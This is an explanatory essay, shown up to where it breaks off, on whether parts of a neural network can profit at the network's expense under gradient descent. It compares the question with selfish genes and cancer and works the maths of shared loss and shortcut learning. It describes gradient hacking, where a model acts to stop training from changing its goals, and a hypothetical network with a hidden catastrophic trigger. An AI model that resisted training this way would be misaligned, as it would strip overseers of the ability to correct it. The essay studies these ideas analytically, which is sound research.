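# Whether gradient descent lets parts of a neural network gain at the whole network's expense

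## How parts of an organism can profit at its expense, and why the question arises for neural networks

A selfish genetic element is a stretch of DNA that promotes its own transmission to the next generation at the expense of other genes, even when it harms the organism or does nothing for it. In *Selfish genetic elements*, Ågren and Clark (2018) trace the first observations to the 1920s and note that biologists have since found such elements in most groups of organisms. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's AI systems, also consist of many parts shaped by one process, gradient descent, which adjusts the network during training. Some people who work on AI safety have asked whether gradient descent could favour a part that makes the whole network worse.

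### How training changes a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its input, such as an image or a passage of text, is written as numbers and passes through layers of simple units called neurons, which multiply and add. The network then produces an output, such as a guess at the next word. Training sets the parameters automatically, usually starting from random values and improving them through many small corrections.

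The corrections depend on the task loss, a single number that measures the network's error on its training data. Developers often add other terms to it, such as a penalty on large parameters. The training objective is the total they want training to minimise. In the simplest case, it is just the task loss.

Take a network with only two parameters, a and b. It multiplies its input by a, then multiplies the result by b. The input is 2 and the right answer is 3. With a = 0.5 and b = 1 the output is 1, and if the loss is the squared error, it equals 4. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to every parameter, that is, how fast the loss would change if one nudged each parameter while holding the rest still. Backpropagation computes all these slopes in one sweep from the output back towards the input:

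- At the output the slope is 2 × (1 − 3) = −4, so a higher output would mean a lower loss.
- The parameter b multiplies 0.5 × 2 = 1, so its slope is −4 × 1 = −4.
- A change in a reaches the output multiplied by the input and by b, so its slope is −4 × 2 × 1 = −8.

Gradient descent then moves each parameter a small distance against its slope. With a step size of 0.01, a becomes 0.58 and b becomes 1.04. The output rises to about 1.21 and the loss falls from 4 to about 3.22. Real training repeats this step many thousands of times or more, on changing samples of data, with up to billions of parameters moving at once.

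Here, a part means any subset of a network's parameters treated as a unit, such as a neuron, a whole layer, or an attention head (a component of language models that moves information from one word's position to another's). A circuit is a part that carries out an identifiable computation between inputs and outputs, such as detecting a curve in an image.

### Fair shares, and what happens without them

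Most animals carry two copies of nearly every gene, one from each parent, on paired chromosomes. The two copies may be different variants. Meiosis, the cell division that leads to gametes (sperm and eggs), places one chromosome from each pair in each gamete. Biologists call this fair because it gives each variant a 50% chance of reaching any given offspring.

When half of an organism's offspring inherit a variant, the variant does better if the organism has more offspring and worse if it has fewer. Suppose an animal carrying one copy of a variant would ordinarily have ten offspring, five of which inherit it. A variant that raises the number of offspring to twelve is passed to six of them. One that cuts the number to eight is passed to four, and becomes rarer over the generations. But if the harmful variant gets into 90% of the offspring instead of half, about seven of the eight inherit it.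 That is more than the five that would inherit a harmless variant, so the harmful one spreads even though the animal has fewer young.

Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, give the general condition for a simple model. A fraction (1 + t)/2 of a carrier's offspring inherit the variant, so t = 0 is fair transmission and t = 1 means that all of them inherit it. The carrier loses a fraction c of its offspring. A rare variant spreads when c < t(1 − c), where the left side is the offspring lost through the carrier's lower fitness and the right side is the offspring gained through biased transmission. If 90% of offspring inherit the variant, t = 0.8, and the variant can spread as long as the carrier loses less than about 44% of its offspring.

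### The t haplotype in mice

Biologists have studied one such variant, the t haplotype, for almost a century. It is a version of chromosome 17 in house mice. A male with one t and one ordinary chromosome makes equal numbers of both sorts of sperm, and the bias arises afterwards. *Bypassing Mendel's First Law* (Friocourt, Perrin and colleagues, 2023) describes the mechanism. Developing sperm cells share gene products through bridges that connect them. Several genes on the t chromosome make products that spread to every cell and over-activate an enzyme controlling the beat of the sperm's tail. Another gene on the same chromosome makes an altered version of the enzyme that counteracts the effect, but this version stays inside the cells that carry the gene. As a result, the ordinary sperm thrash vigorously without getting anywhere, while the t sperm keep moving forward.

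This poison-and-antidote arrangement works only if the genes stay together. Paired chromosomes normally swap segments during meiosis, a process called recombination, and a chromosome that received the poison without the antidote would disable its own sperm. Several stretches of the t chromosome are reversed, which blocks the swapping. Biologists call all such cases "meiotic drive", although the term is slightly inexact here because the harm occurs after meiosis.

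Male mice with one copy of the t haplotype pass it to about 90% of their offspring, while females pass it to the usual half, according to *Polyandry blocks gene drive in a wild house mouse population* (Manser, König and Lindholm, 2020). Embryos that inherit a t from both parents die in the womb. In laboratory crosses reported in *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* (Lindholm, Musolf and colleagues, 2013), litters were 40% smaller when both parents carried a t. This is close to the 45% loss expected if 90% of the sperm and 50% of the eggs carry it.

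These figures are enough to follow the variant through a population. Assume random mating with one male per litter, and let H be the fraction of adults that carry one t. A fraction 0.45H² of all embryos then dies, and the fraction of carriers among the survivors is

H′ = (1.4H − 0.9H²) / (1 − 0.45H²).

Starting from one mouse in ten, repeated application gives:

| Generation | Adults carrying a t | Embryos lost in their matings |
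|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 32% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 54% | 13% |
| Eventually | 67% | 20% |

Nothing in the calculation rewards the t for helping mice. It spreads while the population loses more and more embryos, and it stalls only when so many copies land in doomed embryos that the losses cancel the gain. Manser and colleagues get nearly the same resting point from their own model, 66% carriers. (They put the death rate in such a population at 10%, which would fit about half the mice being carriers rather than two thirds.)

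Researchers observed something very different in a Swiss barn, where only 11.8% of 3,126 newborns carried a t and the share was falling. The model with one male per litter does not include multiple mating, which is common among female house mice. At least 47% of the barn's litters had more than one father. Disabling half of his own sperm is a serious handicap for a male competing with another, and in earlier laboratory trials males with a t sired only about 11% of the offspring when they competed with an ordinary male. When multiple mating is included at the barn's estimated rate of 61%, the model predicts that the t eventually disappears. This is only slightly above the 58% threshold for disappearance, which has wide error bars, but the prediction is consistent with the observed decline. The t does gain an advantage over rival sperm within one male, but whether it gains overall depends on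 how much it harms that male's reproduction.

### Cancer

Conflict can also arise between cells, without any bias in the gametes. Laplane, Lamoureux and colleagues (2025), in *Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression*, start from the standard requirement for natural selection, a population whose members differ heritably in survival and reproduction. The cells of a body meet this requirement because mutations make some cells different from their neighbours, and daughter cells inherit the difference. For example, the gene TP53 can make a damaged cell self-destruct. A cell with a mutation that disables TP53 may survive where others would die, and so may its descendants.

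*Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) describes cancer as cheating, which it defines as a breakdown of shared rules that gives the cheater an advantage at the cell level. Under these rules, cells limit their division, die when the body needs them to, divide labour between tissues, distribute resources and maintain their surroundings. A tumour grows by breaking these rules, and the body may die as a result.

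The gain is usually short-lived, because cancer cells do not normally pass into the next generation, so a tumour dies with its host. Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022), in *Multicellularity in animals*, discuss two features of development that biologists credit with limiting such conflict. An animal that grows from a single cell consists of near-identical clones, and an early separation between body cells and the cells that make gametes leaves a cheating body cell little to gain. Neither feature prevents tumours, because a cell lineage can still profit at the body's expense while the body lasts, and cells cannot foresee the eventual outcome.

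### What makes the conflict possible, and what limits it

The t haplotype and the tumour both depend on variants that differ, some form of copying, and a way for copies to multiply without the organism doing better. Conflict fades if any of these is missing. A driving chromosome that has replaced every rival in a population has nothing left to outcompete, and a mutant cell that cannot divide remains one cell. The third condition matters most. In asexual species, as Ågren and Clark explain, a selfish element can't spread beyond the lineage where it arose. Lineages without the burden tend to displace the one that has it.

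Words like "selfish" and "cheating" are shorthand and don't imply intent. Gardner and Ubeda (2017) define conflict within a genome by its consequences. Two genes are in conflict when the same change to the organism increases one gene's expected representation in future generations, counting copies in relatives, and decreases the other's. Gardner and Ubeda add that pieces of nucleic acid have no literal agendas.

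Selection on most of the genome usually works against a selfish element. The element harms other genes without giving them its transmission advantage, so a mutation that silences it can spread. The biologist Egbert Leigh called this the parliament of genes, and Scott and West built models to test how far it holds. In their models, a suppressor spreads when it removes more harm than it causes. Suppressors therefore spread quickly against elements that distort the organism strongly, while weaker elements may go unsuppressed but do little damage. When Scott and West let selfish elements and suppressors arise continually across the genome, the majority of genes generally prevailed, whatever the genome's size or mutation rate.

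These results apply most directly to elements that gain by altering some trait of the organism, such as its sex ratio. Scott and West treat sperm-disabling drivers as a somewhat separate case, but those have suppressors too. In the review *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues (2026) describe a fruit-fly gene on the X chromosome that disrupts the development of sperm carrying a Y, so that more than 80% of an affected male's offspring are daughters. Biologists rarely see this skew in nature, because a modified copy of the driver on another chromosome produces small RNA molecules that shut the driver down. Drivers tend to be suppressed, but not always. Lindholm and colleagues estimate that the t haplotype arose more than a million years ago, and it still disables sperm.

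### From genes to circuits

Holly Elmore, who trained as an evolutionary biologist, applied the comparison to neural networks in *Genes did misalignment first*, a post she wrote in 2022 and published in April 2025. The post is about gradient hacking, which she likens to cancer. Gradient hacking is a hypothetical situation in which a model, or something inside it, influences how training changes the model. In the version AI safety researchers have discussed most, the trained network pursues its own goals, works out that training might alter them, and adjusts its behaviour to prevent that.

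She also proposes a version that involves no planning, and this is the one she compares to meiotic drive. Some circuits might last until late in training only because they resist being rewritten. She expects this mainly where a part is shielded from updates, either because backpropagation does not reach all of the network or because disturbing the part would increase the loss. She also regards recombination as the main mechanism that keeps genes working for the organism, and sees no direct counterpart to it in gradient descent (one reader suggested dropout, which switches off random neurons during training). Elmore labels the comparison as her own speculation, and her post reports no experiment on a network.

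The two kinds of shielding don't support the analogy equally well. If the error signal never reaches a part, training can't correct it, and the part could in principle persist however much it harms the network. But if disturbing a part would increase the loss, the obvious explanation is that the network relies on it. An embryo also relies on genes it could not develop without, and nobody calls those genes selfish for persisting. The analogy is also limited because ordinary training adjusts one set of parameters in place, so a circuit that survives leaves no copies of itself, and there is no population in which it could become more common.

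The feature of the biological cases most likely to carry over to neural networks is that a part can gain without benefiting the whole. The t haplotype gains through competition among a mouse's sperm, where its effect on the mouse doesn't matter. The corresponding question for a network is whether a part can grow or persist under gradient descent other than by lowering the network's loss.

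## The argument that one shared loss leaves no room for selfish parts

A t haplotype can make up for a mouse's lost offspring by being passed to more than its fair share of the rest. Parts of a network trained by plain gradient descent have no such alternative, because only the slope of the loss determines how each parameter moves. All the parameters share the same loss, which measures the whole network's error, so it seems that a part can gain only if the whole network does too. This shared-loss argument is correct under certain conditions.

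### What each part contributes to a step

In one step of size η, gradient descent moves each parameter by minus η times its slope. If the step is small, the loss changes by roughly the sum, over all parameters, of slope times distance moved. Write g₁, g₂ and so on for the slopes. Then the change in the loss L is

ΔL ≈ −η (g₁² + g₂² + g₃² + …).

Now divide the network into parts so that each parameter belongs to exactly one. Let |g_P|² be the sum of the squared slopes in part P, which is the squared length of that part's share of the gradient. The same sum becomes

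ΔL ≈ −η × (the sum of |g_P|² over all parts).

Squared slopes are never negative, so no part's own update raises the loss. Each part's update lowers the loss unless its slopes are all zero, in which case the part doesn't move. This is true no matter how the network is divided into parts or what each part computes.

In the earlier network, which multiplies its input by a and then by b, the slopes were −8 and −4 and the step size was 0.01. The formula predicts that the change in a lowers the loss by 0.64 and the change in b by 0.16, for a total of 0.80. The loss actually fell from 4 to about 3.22, slightly less than predicted, because the slopes change during the step.

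### When a part gains influence

Training makes no copies of a part, but a part can come to matter more if the weights that carry its output to the rest of the network grow. Let w be the list of these outgoing weights and |w| its length, the square root of the sum of their squares. It is easiest to work with gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in which w changes continuously at the rate −∇L. Here ∇L stands for the slopes of the loss with respect to w. The chain rule gives

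d/dt (½|w|²) = w · dw/dt = −w · ∇L,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up.

The right-hand side also measures how the loss responds to turning the part up or down. Suppose we multiply the part's output by a gate, a number that is 1 when the part is unchanged and 0 when it is removed. Setting the gate to 1.1 has the same effect on the network as making every outgoing weight 10% larger. The slope of the loss with respect to the gate, at 1, is therefore w · ∇L, the growth rate above with its sign reversed. The outgoing weights get longer exactly when turning the part up a little would lower the loss, and shorter exactly when turning it down a little would.

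In the two-parameter network, a can be the part and b its only outgoing weight. With b = 1 and a slope of −4, half the squared length of the outgoing weight grows at a rate of 4. Turning the gate up to 1.1 would raise the output from 1 to 1.1, closer to the right answer of 3, and lower the loss from 4 to 3.61.

The identity covers only small changes to the gate, so it doesn't rule out a part for which setting the gate to 1.1 would lower the loss a little and setting it to 0 would lower it much more. It is also uninformative in networks where a later layer rescales its input so that the length of w doesn't affect the loss. Both sides of the identity are then zero, and under gradient flow the length stays the same whether or not the part is useful.

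### Two modules that must agree

A part might still persist by making the loss rise when it is changed. Suppose a network contains two identical copies of a module, and a later component compares their outputs. The component passes the value on if the outputs match and produces garbage if they differ. Changing either copy alone ruins the network's performance, so it seems that training could never alter them.

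A loss with two parameters captures the idea:

L(p, q) = ((p + q)/2 − 1)² + 100(p − q)².

The parameters p and q are the settings of the two modules. The loss is lowest when both equal 1, and the large second term raises it whenever they differ. At p = q = 0 the loss is 1. A random mutation that changes only p, to 0.1, raises the loss to 0.9025 + 1 = 1.9025, so a search that keeps only improvements rejects the mutation.

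Gradient descent gives a different result. The slope of the second term is 200(p − q) for p and −200(p − q) for q, and both are zero when p and q are equal. Only the first term then contributes, with a slope of −1 for each parameter. A step of size 0.1 moves both parameters to 0.1, and the loss falls to 0.81.

Each slope describes what happens when one parameter moves and the other stays still. On a smooth function, the slope in any combined direction is the sum of these separate slopes, each multiplied by how far its parameter moves, so gradient descent needs no extra mechanism to coordinate the two parameters.

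The contrast with random mutation is less sharp than it appears from these numbers. If p alone changes by δ, the loss becomes 1 − δ + 100.25δ², which is below 1 for any positive δ under about 0.01. Small mutations of a single module can therefore survive selection.

Gradient descent does this well here only because the modules start in perfect agreement. If p starts at 0.001 instead of 0, each step of size 0.1 multiplies the gap between the modules by −39, and the loss exceeds 200 after two steps. Gradient descent is stable only for step sizes below 0.005. At a step size of 0.004, the modules take about 170 steps to cover half the distance to 1. The comparison can slow the change considerably but can't prevent it.

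### Is steepest descent necessary?

Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), a post by Beren Millidge for an AI safety company, makes a more general case. It lists five properties of gradient descent that a harmful part would have to get around:

- Gradient descent computes the slope for every parameter and updates them all simultaneously. A part can't shield its weights, its inputs or its outputs as long as they have a differentiable connection to the loss.
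- It takes the direction of steepest descent, which leaves no slack for a part to spend on something else.
- It has no memory. A part can't make up for a higher loss now by having lowered the loss earlier, or by lowering it later.
- It uses only first derivatives, so damage that would follow from a combination of changes doesn't deter it. It makes the changes and then repairs the damage.
- It is local. The slopes are the same whether or not the loss has a cliff a short distance away.

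Suppose a part H makes another part X produce wrong outputs. Gradient descent then changes H's internal workings, H's inputs, the connections from H to X, X itself, and X's influence on the final output, all at once. Millidge concludes that a part like H probably couldn't form or last long under ideal gradient descent. He limits this conclusion to supervised training on independent samples from a fixed source, and he says his view comes from trying and failing to build small examples by hand.

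Steepest descent is the most debatable of the five. Conjecture's post contrasts it with procedures that find a direction in which the loss falls, but not necessarily the steepest one. Genetic algorithms, for example, try random mutations and keep those that work. The post argues that such procedures allow "trade" between subnetworks and would be much easier for a harmful part to exploit.

A falling loss doesn't guarantee that every part of the network changed in a way that helped lower it. Suppose two parameters have slopes of −3 and −1, and an update raises the first by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1. The loss changes by about −0.3 + 0.1 = −0.2, so the network improves even though the second parameter moved in the wrong direction.

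In *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024) prove that any rule that lowers a loss through continuous or sufficiently small updates can be written as −M⁻¹∇L, where M is a symmetric, positive definite matrix that defines a way of measuring distance between parameter settings. Every such rule is steepest descent under its own measure of distance. For the update above, one suitable M⁻¹ has rows (2/3, −1) and (−1, 2), up to the step size. Because of the −1 entries, each parameter's update also depends on the other's slope. The flatter parameter's own slope pushes it up by 2, but its neighbour's slope pushes it down by 3, so it goes down.

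The guarantee for single parts still holds if M⁻¹ has no entries linking one part to another. Each part then changes according to only its own slopes, and its contribution to the change in loss can't be positive. Giving every parameter its own positive learning rate satisfies this condition, although the result is no longer the steepest direction in the ordinary sense. Steepest descent is therefore sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary, and an arbitrary descent direction isn't sufficient.

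Genetic algorithms fall in between. *Beyond Backpropagation* (2026) derives that, for one family of mutation-and-selection rules, the average accepted mutation points along the negative gradient as mutations become small. On average, then, each part still moves down its own slopes, but individual mutations vary widely. If two parameters have slopes of −3 and −1, and mutations are equally likely in every direction, about 40% of the small mutations that lower the loss move the flatter parameter in the direction that would raise the loss on its own. This leaves some room for selfish parts, but chance decides which way the parameter moves, and a part would need a systematic way to use that room. The post gives no worked example of one.

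The biological cases also suggest that selfish parts depend more on competition within an organism than on random mutation. The t haplotype depends on competition among one male's sperm. A genetic algorithm that scores only whole networks also uses random mutation, but it has no such competition within each network.

### What the argument assumes

The derivation depends on five premises:

- One function of the parameters supplies all the slopes.
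- The slopes are exact.
- The steps are small.
- The network has no influence on its training data.
- "The whole's performance" means that same function.

Ordinary training routinely violates the premises that slopes are exact and steps are small. *LCA* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) measured the effects by splitting the change in loss at each step into one term per parameter, the parameter's slope times the distance it moved. The loss was measured on the entire training set, while the updates came, as usual, from small random batches of data. In several small image-recognition networks, only 50% to 58% of the parameters that affected the loss at a typical step were lowering it. No group of parameters helped all the time, and most switched between helping and hurting.

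Lan and colleagues name noisy batches, momentum (which carries earlier slopes into later steps) and steps that are too long as possible causes. Even the runs without momentum reached only 54%. The first-order sum also overstated the total fall in loss, by 75% in the best case and more than fortyfold in the worst. The argument therefore describes individual steps in real training poorly. It does better on average, because the slopes from random batches are correct on average, so batch noise alone gives no part a steady push in the wrong direction.

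The premise about data matters because it keeps the loss function fixed. Leo Gao's post *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* points out that changing a network's parameters moves it to a different point on the loss landscape but can't alter the landscape's shape. A part does affect which slice of the landscape the other parameters move on. Gao had hoped to build a network by hand in which a stable part steered the rest in this way, but gradient descent on the same loss kept changing that part's parameters too. In reinforcement learning, where a network's actions help determine its training data, the landscape can change shape.

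The argument covers the task loss only if the task loss is the whole training objective. If developers add a penalty on large parameters, gradient descent still follows one function, the sum of the task loss and the penalty. The argument then shows that no part's update raises this sum, but it doesn't rule out updates that raise the task loss.

### A test for a single function

For some update rules it isn't obvious whether one function lies behind them. Calculus provides a test. Let F₁ be the push that the rule gives to parameter θ₁, and F₂ the push it gives to θ₂. If both come from one smooth function, then

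∂F₁/∂θ₂ = ∂F₂/∂θ₁.

The equation means that a nudge to θ₂ changes the push on θ₁ by as much as the same nudge to θ₁ changes the push on θ₂. The rule is the gradient of a smooth function if and only if this holds for every pair of parameters throughout parameter space.

Suppose one parameter, a, descends the loss ab while another, b, descends the loss −ab. The push on a is −b and the push on b is a, so the cross-derivatives are −1 and +1. Because these differ, the system fails the test, as expected when whatever lowers one loss raises the other. Under gradient flow, the two parameters circle forever. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2019) treats such systems as games and reserves the term "potential game" for those that pass the test.

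A failed test doesn't prove conflict, however. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, examine a common shortcut in reinforcement learning that leaves out part of the discount on later rewards. In one of their examples, a program makes two choices in a row and earns a reward only if both are right. The probabilities of choosing correctly are σ(θ₁) and σ(θ₂), where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With a discount factor γ below 1, the shortcut gives the pushes

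F₁ = γσ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂) and F₂ = σ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂).

One cross-derivative is γ times the other, so no function has this update as its gradient. Yet apart from the factor γ in F₁, these are the slopes of σ(θ₁)σ(θ₂), the probability of earning the reward. Both parameters still move so as to increase it, one of them more slowly. (Another of their examples ends much worse.)

The test's result also depends on how one measures the parameters, a caveat that *A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) raises about the matrix of cross-derivatives. The two-choice example passes if θ₁/√γ is used as the parameter instead of θ₁. Passing guarantees a shared function, but a failed test is inconclusive, and one then has to look at the parts' contributions directly.

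### Harmful parts that stay

Gradient descent can still leave harmful parts in place. A part whose slopes are zero doesn't change, though it gains nothing by staying. For example, suppose two faulty components have strengths x and y between 0 and 1, either is enough to spoil the output, and the loss is x + y − xy. At x = y = 1, the loss is 1 and both slopes are zero, so gradient descent changes neither component. Removing one would leave the loss at 1, but removing both would reduce it to 0. If both strengths are 0.99 instead, the slopes are 0.01 and both components shrink, very slowly at first.

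A network can also settle in a local minimum, where no small change to its weights lowers the loss, while still containing a part that raises the loss. The loss also doesn't measure behaviour that the training data never triggers. *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* describes a network that classifies handwritten digits perfectly but also checks each image for the solution to a famous unsolved factoring problem, and does something catastrophic if it finds it. No training image contains the solution, so this network has the same loss as a harmless one, and the gradient doesn't favour either.

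## What it could mean for a part of a network to gain

A part can stay in a network without gaining anything. The hidden factoring check in the digit classifier, for example, persists without becoming more influential. A t haplotype gains by becoming more common in the mouse population, but a network's parts normally don't produce copies of themselves, so gaining has to mean something else for them. "Expense" also has several possible meanings, and the same part can gain at the network's expense under one meaning but not under another.

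### Lewontin's conditions for selection

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: members of a population vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. The conditions don't refer specifically to genes or organisms, so in principle they could apply to the parts of a network.

The parts do vary, since training usually starts from random parameter values. Heredity is more doubtful. A neuron closely resembles itself one training step earlier, but this is one thing persisting, with no parent and no offspring. Differential reproduction is missing altogether. A layer that starts with 512 neurons ends with 512, and no neuron has put a copy of itself in another's place. (Developers sometimes duplicate layers to build a larger network, but that happens outside gradient descent.)

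Strength can partly stand in for numbers. Suppose a part multiplies its input by a and then by b, so that its overall strength is s = ab. Under gradient flow, the chain rule gives

ds/dt = −(a² + b²) L′(s),

where L′(s) is the slope of the loss with respect to the part's strength. If a and b are equal and positive, this becomes

ds/dt = −2s L′(s).

The part's strength grows in proportion to its current value, as a population does, with −2L′(s) as the growth rate per head. Two parts that do the same job have the same slope, so their strengths grow by the same factor. If they start at 0.02 and 0.01 and the network requires a total strength of 1, they end at about 0.67 and 0.33.

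The part with the head start ends up with twice the competing part's share, but the network performs no worse. Each part grows only while more of it would lower the loss, so competition between parts is not evidence of a conflict between a part and the whole.

A looser comparison with evolution doesn't require copying. *Circuit design in biology and machine learning* (Frank 2025) treats natural selection and machine learning as two processes that design circuits, in which credit for performance feeds back to the circuit's components. Every trained part is under selection in this sense. The comparison leaves open whether credit can go to a component that makes performance worse, which is the question that matters for selfish parts.

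### Four measures of gain

There are at least four things one could track in place of a count of copies:

- **Survival:** the part still carries out the same computation later in training.
- **Weight length:** the list of the part's weights gets longer, in the same sense of length as before.
- **Ablation effect:** removing the part changes the network's output or its loss by more than it used to.
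- **Gradient size:** the part receives a longer gradient, so training changes it faster.

Survival is the weakest of these meanings of gain. Frank describes a reservoir network, in which 20 nodes have random connections that never change. Only a final regression, which combines the nodes' values into a prediction, learns from data. The regression used all 20 nodes when there was no penalty on its coefficients, but only 7 when there was a small one. The 13 nodes it left out kept all their connections and could still influence the other 7 through them. They survived because nothing in the procedure could alter them, whether or not they were useful.

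Weight length can mislead in a different way. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Doubling all the incoming weights doubles the neuron's output, and halving the outgoing weight cancels the change. Take a neuron with two inputs, both equal to 1, and suppose that the loss changes by one unit for each unit of output:

| | Original | Rescaled |
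|---|---|---|
| Incoming weights | 3 and 4 | 6 and 8 |
| Outgoing weight | 2 | 1 |
| Length of all three weights | 5.4 | 10.0 |
| Length of the gradient | 7.5 | 14.1 |
| Contribution to the output | 14 | 14 |

The two neurons contribute the same amount for every input, so ablating either has the same effect. But one has nearly twice the weight length and gradient of the other, and only half the outgoing weight. Comparing neurons by length requires correcting for this, for example by multiplying the length of the incoming weights by the length of the outgoing weights, which gives 10 in both columns.

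Plain gradient flow wouldn't turn one version into the other. For a ReLU neuron like this one, it keeps the squared length of the incoming weights minus the squared length of the outgoing weights constant, and that difference is 21 in the original and 99 in the rescaled version. This is one reason growth in the outgoing weights is still informative within a single run, as in the identity that links that growth to the benefit of turning a part up. With a penalty on large weights, the difference no longer stays constant, because the two versions have different penalties.

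Gradient size measures how fast training is changing a part, whether the change strengthens or dismantles it, so a large gradient doesn't necessarily mean the part is gaining. A part that produces large errors may receive a large gradient because training is about to change it, while a faulty part with zero slopes receives none.

Ablation comes closest to measuring a part's influence on what the network does, but the result depends on what replaces the part. If a neuron outputs roughly 14 on every input, setting it to zero disrupts the network, while replacing it with its average of 14 changes almost nothing. Also, if either of two parts can do a job alone, removing one at a time shows no effect, even though removing both would stop the network from doing that job.

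### Three meanings of expense

A part is an immediate expense if removing it and changing nothing else would lower the training objective. It is an expense after retraining if removing it would lower the objective once the rest of the network had adjusted. It is an expense on other data if removing it would improve the network's performance only outside the training set.

A network whose output is the sum of two parts, h and x, can illustrate the difference between an immediate expense and an expense after retraining. The right output is 3, and the training objective is the squared error plus 0.01 × (h² + x²), a small penalty on large values. If h is −1 and x is 4, the output is right, but h cancels part of x.

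| Network | Training objective |
|---|---|
| h = −1, x = 4 | 0.17 |
| h removed, x still 4 | 1.16 |
| h removed, x retrained to 2.97 | 0.089 |
| h kept, both retrained to 1.49 | 0.045 |

Removing h without retraining makes the objective almost seven times worse, so h is not doing immediate harm. After x has adjusted, the objective is only about half what it was at the start, so h now looks harmful. But the intact network hasn't had the same chance to improve. With further training, h changes sign and starts to help, and the intact network does better than the one without h.

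A fair test of expense after retraining therefore gives the same additional training to the networks with and without the part. If a part fails this test, continued training can't repair it. That is a much stronger claim than that the rest of the network could work without the part. Loss barriers are one reason such a part might exist.

A part can gain at the network's expense on other data even when gradient descent works correctly. Suppose a network sorts coloured images of digits into two classes, and the colour matches the class in 90% of the training images. A part that detects colour then helps lower the training loss. In a set of images where the colour matches only 10% of the time, the same part indicates the wrong class 90% of the time. The training gradient contains no information about those images. The part's gain is consistent with the shared-loss argument, which only seems to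 fail if "the whole's performance" means performance on the other images.

### Fitness as a spectral gap

In *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, Xu (2026) explicitly describes training in evolutionary terms, as "Darwinian selection where fitness equals spectral gap". To find the gap, Xu takes the last ten or so updates to all the parameters and finds the main directions of movement, each with a singular value that measures how much of the movement lies along it. If the singular values are 5, 4, 1 and 0.9, the largest relative drop is from 4 to 1, so the gap separates two dominant directions from the rest.

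On Xu's account, a direction separated from its neighbours by a wide gap stays stable and keeps contributing to learning, while directions at the edge of a closing gap mix and stop being distinct. A circuit survives to the end of training if its gap stays open, the curvature of the loss along its direction exceeds the strength of weight decay, and the gradient keeps reinforcing it. Xu labels this criterion heuristic. These "circuits" are directions that run through all the network's weights, so they are not parts in the sense of a subset of parameters.

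This fitness can diverge from the loss because the gap doesn't measure whether the movement is helpful. Reversing the sign of every recorded update would leave all the singular values unchanged, but small steps that had lowered the loss would now raise it.

Xu did find a connection in practice. In a version of GPT-2, a language model, the ratio of singular values at the gap had an absolute correlation of about 0.66 with the loss on held-out data. In a smaller model the figure was 0.36, rising to 0.67 when Xu shifted one series by five measurement windows. The loss in that model changed before the gap did, which is odd if the gap determines success. In another small model, which was learning arithmetic, the amount of movement along a direction had almost no correlation with how much the direction mattered for the loss at that moment.

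The clearest case of a larger gap accompanying worse performance on other data comes from small networks trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Early in training, the gap ratio averaged 2.58 in networks without weight decay and 1.40 in networks with it. All 12 networks with weight decay went on to solve problems they hadn't trained on, but only 1 of the 12 without it did. Xu attributes the higher ratio to memorisation, which repeatedly pushes the parameters in similar directions. Because this compares separate training runs, it doesn't show one circuit displacing a better one inside the same network.

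### Shortcuts as an evolutionary game

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, study networks that classify the coloured digits as 0 to 4 or 5 to 9. The digit is the core feature and its colour is the shortcut. They assume that the network contains one subnetwork for each feature and that the two subnetworks are largely separate.

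The players in their game are the training images, not the subnetworks. An image follows the core strategy if its gradient mainly trains the core subnetwork, and the shortcut strategy if it mainly trains the shortcut subnetwork. The payoff is the fall in that image's own loss. In one of their simulations, the shortcut subnetwork has a head start, with 0.4 units of accumulated training against 0.02 for the core. If an image also trains the other subnetwork half as strongly as its own, their formulas give these payoffs:

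| Strategy of the image | Update trains the core | Update trains the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 1.18 | −0.59 |
| Shortcut | 0.30 | 0.59 |

If all the images follow the core strategy, each gets a payoff of 1.18, twice what each gets if all follow the shortcut. But the core strategy gives a higher payoff than the shortcut only when more than about 57% of the images follow it. If the images are evenly divided, the average payoff is 0.44 for the shortcut and 0.30 for the core strategy.

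Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training on all images at once ends with every image using the shortcut strategy, while training on small random batches ends with every image using the core strategy. Roughly, this is because some small batches happen to contain mostly core images, and the core strategy does well in them. The proofs assume a rule by which more successful strategies spread, but the paper does not derive this rule from gradient descent.

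With all images in one batch, the payoffs add up to the fall in total training loss. A positive total payoff therefore always means the training loss has fallen, though the game can still settle on slower progress than was available. With small batches this is not guaranteed, because the payoffs count only the images in the current batch. The resulting noise gives the shortcut no systematic advantage, and in the model it helps the core.

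In Li and colleagues' experiment, both methods reached 100% accuracy and a loss of about zero on the training images. On test images, full-batch training scored 97.10% and small-batch training 98.06%. If the shortcut explains the difference, it lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on test images from the same source as the training images, without lowering accuracy on the training images themselves. However, the two methods differ in other ways too, and the researchers did not remove the shortcut subnetwork to measure its effect on accuracy.

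To check whether the subnetworks exist, they froze the rest of the network and trained new final layers to read out the digit or the colour, with a penalty that favoured using few neurons. Of the 32 neurons in the last hidden layer, the digit readout used three and the colour readout used one. The two features are therefore separate at the end of this small network, but the theory requires them to be separate throughout.

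### A circuit that changes hands

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) follows the influence of particular parts inside one network, which neither of the previous two papers does. It studies subject–verb agreement in English, where a language model should prefer "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Yao and colleagues examined copies of the language model Pythia-1b saved at different points in its training.

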